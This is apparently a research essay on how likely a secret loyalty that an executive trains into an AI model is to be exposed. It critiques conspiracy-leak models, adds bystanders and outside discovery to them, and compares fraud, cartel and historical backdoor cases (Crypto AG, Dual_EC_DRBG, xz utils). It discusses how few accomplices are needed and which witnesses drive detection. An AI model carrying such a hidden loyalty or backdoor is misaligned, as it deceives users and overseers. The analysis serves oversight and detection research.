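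As a result, Grimes's formula cannot reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years, and the shortest time he reported for any theory was 3.15 years. A consistent version would multiply together the chances of silence in each year, which makes the chance of exposure 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t). A faked moon landing would then reach a 95% chance of exposure in about 1.8 years instead of 3.68.

The fault hardly affects a small group. For ten people over two years at 0.44%, the consistent version gives 8.4% and Grimes's gives 8.2%.

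The choice of time unit also matters for large groups. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used a weekly leak rate of 7.69 × 10⁻⁸, the yearly PRISM rate divided by 52, so the maximum hazard became one leak a week rather than one a year. He found that a cover-up involving 2.1 million telecoms employees would have an even chance of exposure within 5 weeks. With the yearly formula, no group of any size could reach an even chance in less than 36 weeks.

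The 2021 paper also modeled a growing number of participants. Grimes estimated how many researchers would have to join a cover-up from the number of scientific papers on COVID-19, which rose steeply through the pandemic. A cover-up involving only public health bodies had an even chance of lasting 171 weeks. Including the researchers cut this to 50 weeks.

### Who revealed the secrets, and who believed them

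The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the three cases cannot support a general leak rate because all three were exposed, and nobody can sample the secrets that were not. Conspiracies that stayed hidden may have had members who were more careful or had more to lose. In his original paper, Grimes accepted that using exposed cases might make p too high, but thought his inflated head counts more than offset this. The two errors push p in opposite directions, but nobody knows the size of the first, so it isn't clear which is larger.

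Robbins commented on the journal's website that one of the three leak rates was more than 50 times the other two, and the economist Richard Tol commented that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest. His reply defends the argument against large conspiracies reasonably well, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how risky a ten-person secret is, because the lowest rate is the least cautious choice for that purpose.

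Hagen also disputes the Tuskegee dates. He thinks the secret lasted 40 years because the doctors deceived the men from 1932. He takes this as proof that thousands of people can keep a secret for decades. But even at Grimes's PRISM rate, 6,700 people would have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so one such case doesn't contradict the model. The doctors also published their findings in medical journals throughout, so the study was never much of a secret from anyone but the men in it.

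Drawing on another philosopher, M Dentith, Hagen makes an observation that is especially useful for an AI company: none of the three people who revealed the secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Whitehurst found fraud in a laboratory where he worked, Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job, and Snowden came across the surveillance programmes as a contractor. Hagen adds that all three still worked inside the institutions concerned. In the terms used for a secret loyalty, they were bystanders. Strictly, then, the 0.44% rate describes how long 28 analysts kept a secret before somebody else revealed it. The true rate at which participants talk could be lower.

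A leak may also fail to expose anything. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, said publicly in 2006 that his employer was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. Before Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, a group that included Public Health Service employees had sent an editorial about it to two national newspapers, without result. Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough is therefore too strong. For a secret loyalty, the leak rate should count only disclosures with enough evidence to convince a journalist, a regulator or the company's board.

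### Are people's decisions to stay silent independent?

Ryan Ross raises a more technical objection in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2022). Multiplying the chances of silence is valid only if each person's silence in a given year is independent of other people's silence and of his own the year before. Ross thinks both assumptions are wrong. Someone who has kept a secret for ten years has shown that he can keep secrets, so he is more likely to keep this one for another year. A leader can also threaten everyone below him, which makes all of them less likely to talk.

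Suppose, for illustration, that half of all groups are careless and have a 20% chance of exposure each year, while the other half are careful and have a 1% chance. A group chosen at random has about a 10% chance of exposure in its first year. Most of the careless groups will be caught within ten years, so a group that has lasted that long is probably careful, and its chance of exposure in the following year is only about 3%. A formula with one constant yearly chance would overstate the risk to a secret that has already survived for years. A leak may therefore be most likely to reveal a loyalty in the first year or two after it goes into a model.

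Pressure from a leader might also end suddenly. If the executive left the company or lost the board's support, several accomplices who had each been afraid to speak alone might talk in the same month. People may not believe a single unsupported account, so several together could matter more than Grimes's model allows.

Ross doubts that anyone can measure p properly. An experiment would need volunteers who were comfortable with dishonesty and faced ruinous consequences for telling, and no ethics board would approve it.

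### Why small groups escape the argument

For an executive's plan, the most important objection is Ross's point that the model gives no reason to doubt a conspiracy that starts with a few people and never needs more. At Grimes's preferred leak rate, a group of 100 would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, and the chance after a century would be only 4%. This is consistent with Grimes's own conclusion that secrets last mainly because few people know them.

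One reply is that small conspiracies have to grow. The philosopher Brian Keeley argued in 1999 that when investigators find nothing, believers in a conspiracy have to suppose that the investigators are part of it too, until the supposed group is implausibly large. Ross answers that conspirators can mislead investigators without recruiting them.

At an AI company, the people most like Keeley's investigators are the evaluators, red-teamers and release approvers. The executive doesn't need their cooperation, so Ross is right that the number of participants can stay small. But Grimes's formula covers only participants, so it leaves out the kind of people who revealed all three of Grimes's cases.

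Grimes's 2021 reply to the objection about compartments shows the same gap. He argued that dividing a medical fraud into compartments would fail because other scientists check published claims for themselves, so all of them would have to be in on it. This argument works less well for a language model, because outsiders cannot see the training data or repeat the training. They can see how the model behaves, though, so they might discover the loyalty. Counting them as participants, as Grimes does with scientists, hides the difference between people who keep the secret and people who might discover it.

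### Adding bystanders and outside discovery

It is easy to extend the model by adding up the separate ways in which a secret can come out:

hazard = (participants × leak rate) + (bystanders × chance of realising × chance of telling) + outside discovery

All probabilities are for one year, and the exposure formula is unchanged. The leak rate and the chance of telling should count only disclosures that people would believe. The terms are rates that add up, so the hazard can exceed 1 and the 63% limit no longer applies.

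*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how countries could check one another's promises about AI, supports separating participants from bystanders. Its list of staff who would know about a false declaration to inspectors includes the officials who order or coordinate it, the engineers who get round the technical checks, and the researchers and engineers on the declared project who could notice that part of the declaration was false. That last group corresponds to the second term in the formula.

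Nobody has measured these quantities at an AI company, so the values in this example are illustrative. Participants leak at the hair analysts' rate of 0.44% a year. There are 100 bystanders, close to the earlier rough figure for the post-training staff of a large company. Each has a 1% chance a year of realising what is going on, and a bystander who does has a 10% chance of telling someone who can act. Outsiders have a 5% chance a year of discovering the loyalty.

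With ten participants, the hazard is 0.044 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.194, and the chance of exposure over two years is 32%. The table gives the results for smaller groups.

| Participants | Bystanders | From participants | From bystanders | From outside | Exposure over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.4% | 10% | 5% | 32% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9% | 10% | 5% | 27% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.4% | 1% | 5% | 19% |
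| 2 | 10 | 0.9% | 1% | 5% | 13% |

With these values, going from ten participants to two lowers the chance of exposure by only five percentage points. One accomplice is more than four times as dangerous to the executive as one bystander, but there are so many more bystanders that together they produce most of the risk. If ten people rather than 100 were in a position to notice anything, the chance would fall from 27% to 13%. Under these assumptions, automation would help an executive more by removing witnesses than by replacing accomplices.

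The ranking depends on the assumed values. If participants leaked at 4.4% a year, ten times the hair analysts' rate, exposure over two years would be 69% with ten participants and 38% with two, so the number of participants would matter a great deal. With the original leak rate, two participants and 100 bystanders, exposure also depends heavily on the chance that a bystander realises what is happening. If that chance were 5% a year instead of 1%, exposure would be 67%. At 0.1%, it would be 13%, the same as with ten bystanders at 1%.

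The chance of telling is just as uncertain. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that over 90% of the whistleblowers in its sample were insiders, and that roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. This is some evidence that people with a good view of an organisation do speak up. But the sample includes only people who spoke, so we can't tell from it how many others knew and said nothing, and we can't use it to estimate the 10%.

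The formula also leaves out bystanders who realise what is happening but stay silent at first. With 100 bystanders, there would be about two of these by the end of two years. If the executive had only two accomplices, they would double the number of people who knew besides him. These bystanders could still speak later, perhaps after leaving the company, so the formula understates exposure over longer periods.

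For a company that wants to expose such a plan, the chance of telling may be the easiest value to change. Raising it from 10% to 20% would increase the chance of exposure over two years from 27% to 40%, with two participants and 100 bystanders. Increasing the number of accomplices from two to ten would make a smaller difference.

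## How often do real corporate secrets come out?

Grimes's leak rates come from three government secrets, which differ a good deal from a secret that a business leader keeps for private gain. Corporate fraud and price fixing are closer comparisons, because a few people know, they profit from silence, and colleagues, customers or auditors might notice. Researchers estimate that about a third of frauds at large American companies come out, and that a price-fixing cartel has a roughly 11% to 24% chance of ending in any one year.

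### Who exposes fraud at large companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) covers all reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, the media 14% and auditors 14%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, revealed only 6%. Before a 2002 law tightened company accounting rules, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found just 35% of the cases.

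The figures changed slightly before publication. Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010) put the whistleblowers' share at 17% of 216 cases. In both versions, employees exposed more frauds than any other single source, but still fewer than one in five.

Money helped explain why employees spoke up. Dyck and colleagues found that financial rewards for exposing frauds against the government increased detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Concern for reputation seemed a weak motive, except for journalists covering large cases.

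All these cases had already come out, so they can't tell us how many other frauds did not.

### How many frauds stay hidden

Dyck and his co-authors later found a way to estimate the hidden share. In late 2001 the American energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen and had to find another auditor. The new auditors had strong reasons to look hard at these companies' accounts, as did journalists, investors and the companies' own staff.

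Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment. They assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. Under those assumptions, the rate of exposed fraud among Andersen's former clients is the true rate for all companies. Dividing the rate of exposed fraud among other companies by that true rate gives the share of fraud that normally comes out.

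"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. One measure was whether a company had to correct its accounts for more than a clerical error. The published totals imply that about 51 former Andersen clients (14.4%) did, against 117 other companies (4.9%). If both groups misreported equally often, and the scrutiny after Andersen's collapse exposed all the misreporting by its former clients, then about a third of such misreporting normally comes out (4.9 / 14.4 = 0.34).

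The best estimate of the share of frauds detected is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). It combines corrected accounts with frauds that auditors exposed, because a new auditor was most likely to catch these two kinds. The estimate was 0.29 using only frauds that auditors exposed, 0.47 using securities fraud lawsuits and 0.52 using SEC enforcement cases. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the share at one quarter.

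The assumption that Andersen's clients were typical held up fairly well. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, they were no more likely than other companies to show signs of fraud. In 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups' rates of exposure did not differ significantly.

The one-third estimate assumes that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients, which is almost certainly false. If it exposed only 80%, the share of fraud that normally comes out would be about 27%, so one third is an upper limit. The estimate is also less reliable because only 21 frauds in the sample came out through auditors, corrected accounts are not always fraudulent, and the companies in the lawsuits settled before any court ruled on intent.

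About one third of frauds eventually come out. If we assume that each fraud has five years in which to come out, that is a chance of about 8% a year. These figures are for companies that publish audited accounts.

### Frauds against an employer

An executive who makes a model loyal to himself is also misusing his company's resources. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people who cheated the organisation they worked for, from 143 countries and territories.

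The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third came out within six months, and 5% lasted longer than five years. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of the frauds, close to the share at large American companies.

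About 1% came out because a perpetrator confessed. Some of the tips may have come from accomplices, but the low figure fits Hagen's observation that the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets had not taken part in them.

The number of perpetrators made a large difference to the losses and none to the median duration.

| Perpetrators | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| One | $55,000 | 12 months |
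| Two | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | $324,000 | 12 months |
| *By position* | | |
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months |

If every extra participant added the same risk of a leak, frauds with three or more perpetrators should have ended sooner than those with fewer. ACFE suggests that people working together can get round controls more easily, which might cancel out the extra risk. Or participants may rarely cause the exposure, so their number would matter less than the number of bystanders, as in the extended version of Grimes's formula.

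Rank mattered much more. Executives' frauds lasted almost three times as long as those of ordinary employees, probably because executives can override controls and fewer people question them. Of those who were caught, 12% of executives received no punishment from their organisations, compared with 2% of employees.

The sample is strongly biased, however. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations with an identified perpetrator, so the sample contains no undetected frauds.

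Suppose 100 frauds begin, 33 of them eventually come out, and half of those do so within a year. Someone who sees only the 33 would put the chance of detection in the first year at 50%, but for all 100 frauds it is about 17%. This is only an illustration, because the one-third share comes from a different kind of fraud. Still, a median of 12 months among detected frauds doesn't mean that a new fraud has an even chance of lasting a year.

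Fraud can also be detected inside an organisation without becoming public. Management learned of the fraud in 64% of the cases and the board in 25%, but the organisations alerted the media in only 1%. Among organisations that did not refer the case to law enforcement, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. An AI company that discovered a secret loyalty could likewise dismiss the people responsible and retrain the model without telling anyone outside the company.

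### Price-fixing cartels

A price-fixing cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. The best-known way to estimate how often authorities catch cartels comes from a 1991 paper by Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard. They assumed that cartels form at random and that each has the same chance of ending in any year. The average lifetime is then one divided by the yearly chance of ending, so an average of six years among caught cartels would imply a chance of about 17% a year.

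Most studies find that discovered cartels lasted five to seven years on average, according to *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (Harrington and Wei, 2017). The table gives the published yearly detection rates listed in that paper, and one for Spain from *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019), a staff paper from the country's competition authority. The last column divides each rate among an assumed 20 people.

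| Caught cartels | Yearly rate | Rate per person if 20 people know |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961–88 (184 convictions) | 13–17% | 0.7–0.9% |
| European Union, 1969–2007 (86 convictions) | about 13% | 0.7% |
| More than 20 developing countries, 1995–2013 (over 200 cartels) | 24% | 1.4% |
| Spain, 2011–18 | 10.7% | 0.6% |

Other researchers have reported similar figures. Merino Troncoso (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation of Detection Probabilities*, estimated a detection probability of about 15% for cartels discovered between 2011 and 2016.

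Harrington and Wei show that these rates measure the yearly chance that a cartel ends for any reason, including collapsing by itself, for example when market conditions change. Many economists have misread them as the chance that the authorities catch a cartel. If the yearly chance of collapse is k and the yearly chance of discovery is q, a cartel survives the year with probability (1 − k) × (1 − q). Researchers can estimate only this product from the lifetimes of caught cartels. A 15% chance of ending could mean a 15% chance of discovery and no collapses, or a 10% chance of collapse and a 5.6% chance of discovery. The published rates are therefore upper limits on the chance of discovery.

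Uncaught cartels may also differ from caught ones, which could bias the results. Harrington and Wei found that the caught cartels are a fair sample if all cartels have the same chances of collapse and discovery, because the authorities then catch the same fraction of young cartels as of old ones.

Discovered cartels give a biased estimate of how long cartels last when cartels differ from one another. If they differ mainly in how easy they are to discover, careless cartels are overrepresented, and the data understate how long careful ones last. If they differ mainly in stability, many short-lived cartels collapse before anyone notices, and the data overstate the average lifetime. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, Harrington and Wei calculated that the error in average lifetime is at most about 10% in one direction and 15% in the other. After allowing for this bias, Harrington and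 Wei estimated that a cartel has on average a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both.

None of this shows how many cartels escape detection. Caught cartels could have the same average lifetime in a country where the authorities eventually find every cartel that has ended as in one where they find only one in ten. Harrington and Wei criticise a legal brief for citing estimates that more than two-thirds of such conspiracies go undetected, because the lifetimes of caught cartels cannot support that figure.

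Ormosi's *A tip of the iceberg?* borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations, in which they catch, mark and release some animals and see how many of them turn up in the next catch. Similarly, the authorities may catch a company in a cartel again after it goes back to doing business. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, this method gave a yearly chance of detection mostly between 10% and 20% for cartels in the European Union from 1985 to 2009. This range is also an upper limit, because the method still starts from companies that the authorities have caught at least once.

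### From a cartel's rate to one person's

Grimes's formula uses a leak rate for each person. If a cartel has a 15% chance of ending in a year and 20 people know about it, all equally likely to leak, the annual rate per person would be 1 − 0.85^(1/20), or about 0.8%. This is around 2,000 times the rate Grimes derived from PRISM, 33 times his FBI rate, and nearly twice the hair analysts' 0.44%. At 0.8%, ten people would have a 15% chance of exposure over two years, compared with about 8% at the hair analysts' rate.

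No study in the table measured how many people knew, so the figure of 20 is an assumption, and the per-person rate depends heavily on it. The same 15% works out to 1.6% per person if ten people knew and 0.3% if 50 did.

The 0.8% is probably too high for a leak rate, because it also includes collapses and discoveries by outsiders. Employee tips exposed 24% of the frauds in ACFE's data. If insiders caused the same share of endings here, the leak rate would be about 0.2%. Employee tips include those from bystanders, so the rate for participants could be even lower.

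Dividing the risk equally could also be wrong. Three people with a leak rate of 0.8% each would have a 2.4% chance of exposure in a year. But if the risk comes mostly from outsiders who notice something, a secret shared by three could be almost as exposed as one shared by 20, and the yearly chance could be closer to the full 15%. The unchanged duration in ACFE's cases is some evidence for this, but it's weak because of how ACFE collected the cases.

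In the earlier example with 100 bystanders and some outside discovery, using a leak rate of 0.8% instead of 0.44% makes little difference. It raises the chance of exposure over two years from 32% to 37% with ten participants, and from 27% to 28% with two.

### What carries over to an AI company

Ordinary employees would probably be important in exposing a secret loyalty too. They were the largest single source of exposure both in Dyck and colleagues' first study and in ACFE's cases. In ACFE's sample, organisations with a formal way of reporting fraud detected it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months elsewhere. The reporting channel doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference, because these organisations may also have had better controls in general. Executives' frauds tend to go undetected for a long time, and a secret loyalty probably would too, because the person who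 orders it is by assumption near the top.

The Andersen episode suggests that a scandal at one company can expose secrets at others. Former Andersen clients were about three times as likely as other companies to have their misconduct exposed. If a secret loyalty came out at one AI developer, customers and governments might examine other developers' models much more closely, and executives at those developers could not control when that happened.

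Leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the penalty for a company that reports its own cartel, may not carry over to secret model loyalties. Park and colleagues concluded that such programmes make detection more likely, according to a summary by García-Verdugo and colleagues, although Ormosi found that cooperation between European and American authorities had helped more. A researcher who regretted helping an executive might have no similar promise. A company's board could offer one by guaranteeing lenient treatment to the first participant who comes forward with evidence.

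Fraud also leaves a financial trail. Internal and external audits, document checks and account comparisons exposed about a quarter of ACFE's cases. At large companies, lawyers can profit from looking for fraud too. Dyck and colleagues note that specialist law firms file suits and search the accounts for false statements whenever a share price drops sharply. Training a narrow loyalty into a model might take only a few fine-tuning runs, with no missing funds and no effect on the share price.

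Victims of fraud and price fixing often have a loss to complain about. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips in ACFE's data, and a cartel's customers may report suspicious price changes. Users steered towards a teapot museum would have no such loss, and even if a recommendation harmed them, they would find it hard to trace the harm to a secret loyalty from a single conversation.

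Without these aids to detection, the yearly chance of exposure could be well below a cartel's 15%. If only employees' tips remained, it would be 24% of that, or about 3.6% a year. Over five years, the chance of exposure would be 17%, compared with 56% at 15% a year.

Anyone can question a released model as often as they like, whereas few people can inspect a company's private accounts or sit in on a cartel's meetings. A model also repeats its behaviour for every user who meets the right conditions, so a researcher who suspects a loyalty can run the same test thousands of times. Data on fraud and cartels don't cover this kind of testing, so the chance that outsiders would discover a loyalty has to be estimated from experiments on models.

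## How long did earlier secret manipulations of technology last?

Like a secret loyalty, three well-known manipulations of security technology sat inside products that customers used. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold rigged cipher machines for about half a century. A suspect American standard for generating random numbers stayed in force for almost eight years. A backdoor into Linux computers lasted about five weeks after its release. The useful facts about each case are who ordered the manipulation, how many people knew, when anyone first suspected it, and when and how it was proved.

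### Crypto AG

The Crypto AG affair began as an arrangement between one executive and a foreign government. Boris Hagelin, the Swedish inventor who founded the company, agreed over dinner in Washington in 1951 to sell his best cipher machines only to countries that the United States approved. Other countries would get older, weaker models, and he would receive compensation for the lost sales. The fullest account is a Washington Post investigation, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

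In the 1960s Crypto AG, which had been withholding its secure machines, began selling weakened ones. The NSA designed the inner workings of the company's first electronic model so that NSA analysts could break the messages. After that the company made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for the rest. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two museum founders who advised the journalists, adds that Hagelin knew of a similar weakness in a mechanical model and kept quiet while customers ordered many of them. He also hid the arrangement from his son Bo, who handled sales in the Americas.

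In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm helped conceal the owners. Only one member of the new board, the chief executive Sture Nyberg, knew of the CIA's involvement. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, also notes that the new owners hid their role from the employees.

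Heinz Wagner, who became chief executive in 1976, could not run the deception alone. He had no background in cryptography, and his researchers kept finding the weaknesses and repairing them. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, strengthened a machine that Syria had complained about, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian messages. Wagner dismissed him in March 1977. This angered the American agencies, which thought a resentful former employee was more dangerous than one on the payroll.

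Accounts differ on what Frutiger knew. According to the CIA's internal history, he had worked out the secret. In a 2020 newspaper interview described by Crypto Museum, he said he had known about the project, cooperated with the agencies, and chosen to leave for reasons of conscience.

In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, tested the company's machines and concluded that they could break one by comparing 100 characters of an encrypted message with the original text. Caflisch later designed a cipher that the NSA feared it could not read. The factory built 50 machines with her design before executives noticed. The company sold those to banks and put the weak design back into the rest.

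Wagner did not dismiss either of them. Managers blocked the engineers' repairs and discouraged their questions. Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted. They took this to mean that the German government had imposed limits, and the explanation seemed to quieten them. Caflisch stayed until 1995, and Spörndli worked there for 16 years.

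The agencies decided they needed an expert inside the company who knew the secret, and it took several attempts to find one. According to Crypto Museum, two early candidates contributed almost nothing, and a head of research who was told could not cope with the secret and began drinking. In 1979 the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, who became the company's scientific adviser. He met American and German code experts every six weeks and brought back designs for the engineers to build. His reputation discouraged colleagues from challenging him.

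The two histories name about ten people inside the company who knew, or probably knew, between 1970 and 2018. Usually two or three of them were there at once, among a staff that passed 250 in the 1970s. These numbers are close to the two to eight participants estimated earlier for a secret loyalty. The need for Widman also supports the assumption that an executive without technical skill must recruit someone who has it. But far more people knew in total, including officers of the CIA, the NSA and the BND, and officials in Britain, Sweden and Switzerland.

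### Forty-three years from accusation to proof

In 1977 Crypto AG's head of research told the Swiss Federal Police essentially the whole secret, that German and American intelligence organisations owned the company and had it build deliberate flaws into machines for export. The episode appears in *Affaire Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence.

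The police asked the army's signals office for advice, and in April 1979 the office recommended obtaining a suspect machine abroad and analysing it. The purchase was delayed, and in March 1980 the head of the Federal Police dropped the idea of a criminal investigation. An informed insider had told the police the truth, and they had the power to act, but nothing came of the report because nobody tested a machine.

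If Frutiger was a witting participant, as he later claimed, his disclosure allows a rough check on the leak rates from corporate secrets. Three people knowing at any one time for 48 years gives 144 person-years, so one disclosure is a rate of about 0.7% per person per year, close to the 0.8% derived from cartels. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, though, and this disclosure exposed nothing.

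Customers had suspicions too. By 1976 the Italians and Egyptians had found a weakness in one machine and demanded an explanation, and in 1979 the Argentine navy found a weakness in another machine. According to Crypto Museum, the Argentines accepted a repair but asked the company not to warn their neighbours, whose messages they wanted to be able to attack. Customers who discover a hidden weakness may therefore keep it secret so they can use it themselves.

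In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, and held him for about nine months. He knew nothing about the rigging. The company paid $1 million to free him, which the BND had secretly supplied, and later dismissed him. He took his suspicions to journalists, and in 1994 he appeared in a Swiss television report with Frutiger, whose identity the programme concealed. The police opened a second inquiry but could not establish who owned the company.

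The Délégation des Commissions de gestion found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had had reliable information about the company's ownership and its weakened machines since the autumn of 1993. The service used this information to read foreign messages itself, later with American consent, and told neither the police nor the ministers responsible.

In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published evidence from a 1975 meeting at which an NSA cryptographer had advised Crypto AG under the name of a front company. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran, whose arrest of Bühler had started the crisis, resumed buying almost at once. The BND had already sold its share to the CIA for about $17 million because it feared exposure. The CIA continued the operation until 2018, when it sold off Crypto AG, which software encryption had made much less useful.

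Proof came in February 2020, when the German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television published a story based on a 96-page CIA history from 2004 and a German account from 2008. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) summarised the story the next day. The German service had added comments to the copy of the CIA history that reached the journalists. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, the security specialist Schneier (2020) wrote that people in his field had long known about the rigging and that only the documents were new.

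Andreas Linde, who bought the company's international business in 2018, told the journalists that he had regarded the allegations as rumours. He was reassured that governments were still customers, because he assumed they had tested the machines. Some had, but he had no way of knowing what they found.

The parliamentary inquiry ran from February to November 2020 and drew on files that officials had found in an old military bunker. According to Swissinfo, the inquiry's report treated the long concealment from the cabinet as a sign that the cabinet had supervised the intelligence services poorly. The cabinet disagreed, replying that a small circle of intelligence leaders had kept the secret and so escaped political control, Michael Shields of Reuters reported.

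### Dual_EC_DRBG

In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Encryption programs use random numbers to make secret keys. A computer usually calculates a long stream of these numbers from a small amount of real randomness. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages.

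Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step it calculates s × Q and releases most of the result as its random output. It also calculates s × P and uses the result as its next secret number. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible, so an outsider who sees the output cannot find s.

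The weakness depends on how someone chose the constants. Suppose the designer picked a number e, kept it private, and arranged that P = e × Q. An outsider who knows e can take the output and multiply it:

e × (s × Q) = s × (e × Q) = s × P

This is the generator's next secret number, and anyone who has it can calculate everything that follows. The generator drops a few digits of each output, but a computer can quickly try every possibility for them.

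Nobody can tell from P and Q whether the designer kept e. In roughly the same way, taking a padlock apart may show that a master key would fit, but not whether the manufacturer has one.

Some experts who worked on the standard saw the problem before NIST published it. In October 2004 a NIST employee asked where Q had come from. According to emails that NIST released years later, a colleague on the project replied that the NSA had rejected a more open way of generating Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In January 2005 two employees of a Canadian encryption company applied for a patent that described how such constants could give someone hidden access, and how to avoid it.

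The public warning came in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in a short conference talk how someone who knew e could break the generator. They said they were not accusing NIST of putting in a backdoor on purpose. That November, a *Wired* columnist asked whether the NSA had done so and advised readers to avoid the method.

NIST kept the method in its standard for more than six years after the talk. The standard described a way for users to generate their own constants, but official certification required the published ones. Dual_EC_DRBG was the default in one of the security company RSA's main software toolkits from 2004 to 2013. RSA later said it had relied on NIST to judge the concerns raised in 2007.

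In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden. The *New York Times* reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and quoted one that described how the agency had become the standard's only editor. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the method, and RSA soon told its customers the same. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

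In December 2013 Reuters reported that RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a contract that made the method the toolkit's default. Former employees told Reuters that the deal had raised no alarm because business leaders, rather than technologists, had handled it. RSA denied ever signing a contract with the intention of weakening its products. Both accounts could be true if the people who signed the contract did not understand what the method might allow.

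No published source gives the number of people who knew. If the NSA's designers kept e, they must have known, and so must the analysts who used it. Nobody outside the agency has produced e, so the case against the NSA is strong but rests on documents and circumstances.

Juniper Networks, an American company that makes firewalls, devices that filter the traffic entering a network, had used Dual_EC_DRBG in some of its firewalls since 2008, with its own Q. In December 2015 it announced that an internal review had found unauthorized code. Outside researchers compared old and new versions of the software and found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Whoever knew the matching secret number could have read customers' protected traffic for about three years. Juniper had believed that a second generator made the weakness harmless, but a programming error had let the unprotected output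 through.

Somebody had therefore taken over a weakness already in the product. A secretly loyal model might pose a similar risk to its principal, because another person who learned of a hidden trigger could use it or perhaps retrain the model to serve someone else.

### xz utils

xz utils is a free program for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small improvements. Other accounts, whose owners nobody has identified, complained during 2022 that the project was moving too slowly and needed another maintainer. Jia Tan gradually took on more work and by 2023 was publishing new versions.

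The version of xz utils released in late February 2024 contained hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux machines. Some test editions of Linux adopted it within weeks. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to xz utils and published his findings on March 29. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions almost immediately, before they had reached most ordinary users.

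A programmer at Fedora, a Linux distributor, had come close to discovering the hidden code. He said afterwards that he had helped Jia Tan remove error messages that the code was causing. He had no reason to suspect a respected maintainer. Freund had also seen an odd error message a few weeks earlier, but it only made sense to him once he looked into the delay.

Nobody has publicly shown who was behind the name, or whether it was one person or several. The patience of the effort led many specialists to suspect a government. Collin and the distributors contributed unwittingly, so as few as one person could have known.

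### Why suspicion was not enough

The table puts the three cases together. The years between suspicion and proof run from the first clear accusation or public warning.

| | Crypto AG | Dual_EC_DRBG | xz utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | The founder, by agreement with US intelligence; from 1970 the CIA and BND as owners | The NSA, according to leaked documents | Unknown |
| How many knew | About ten named insiders over 48 years, usually two or three at once; many more in intelligence services | Not published | Unknown, possibly one |
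| First suspicion | Customers by the mid-1970s; accusation to police in 1977 | Experts on the standard in 2004–05; public warning in August 2007 | March 2024 |
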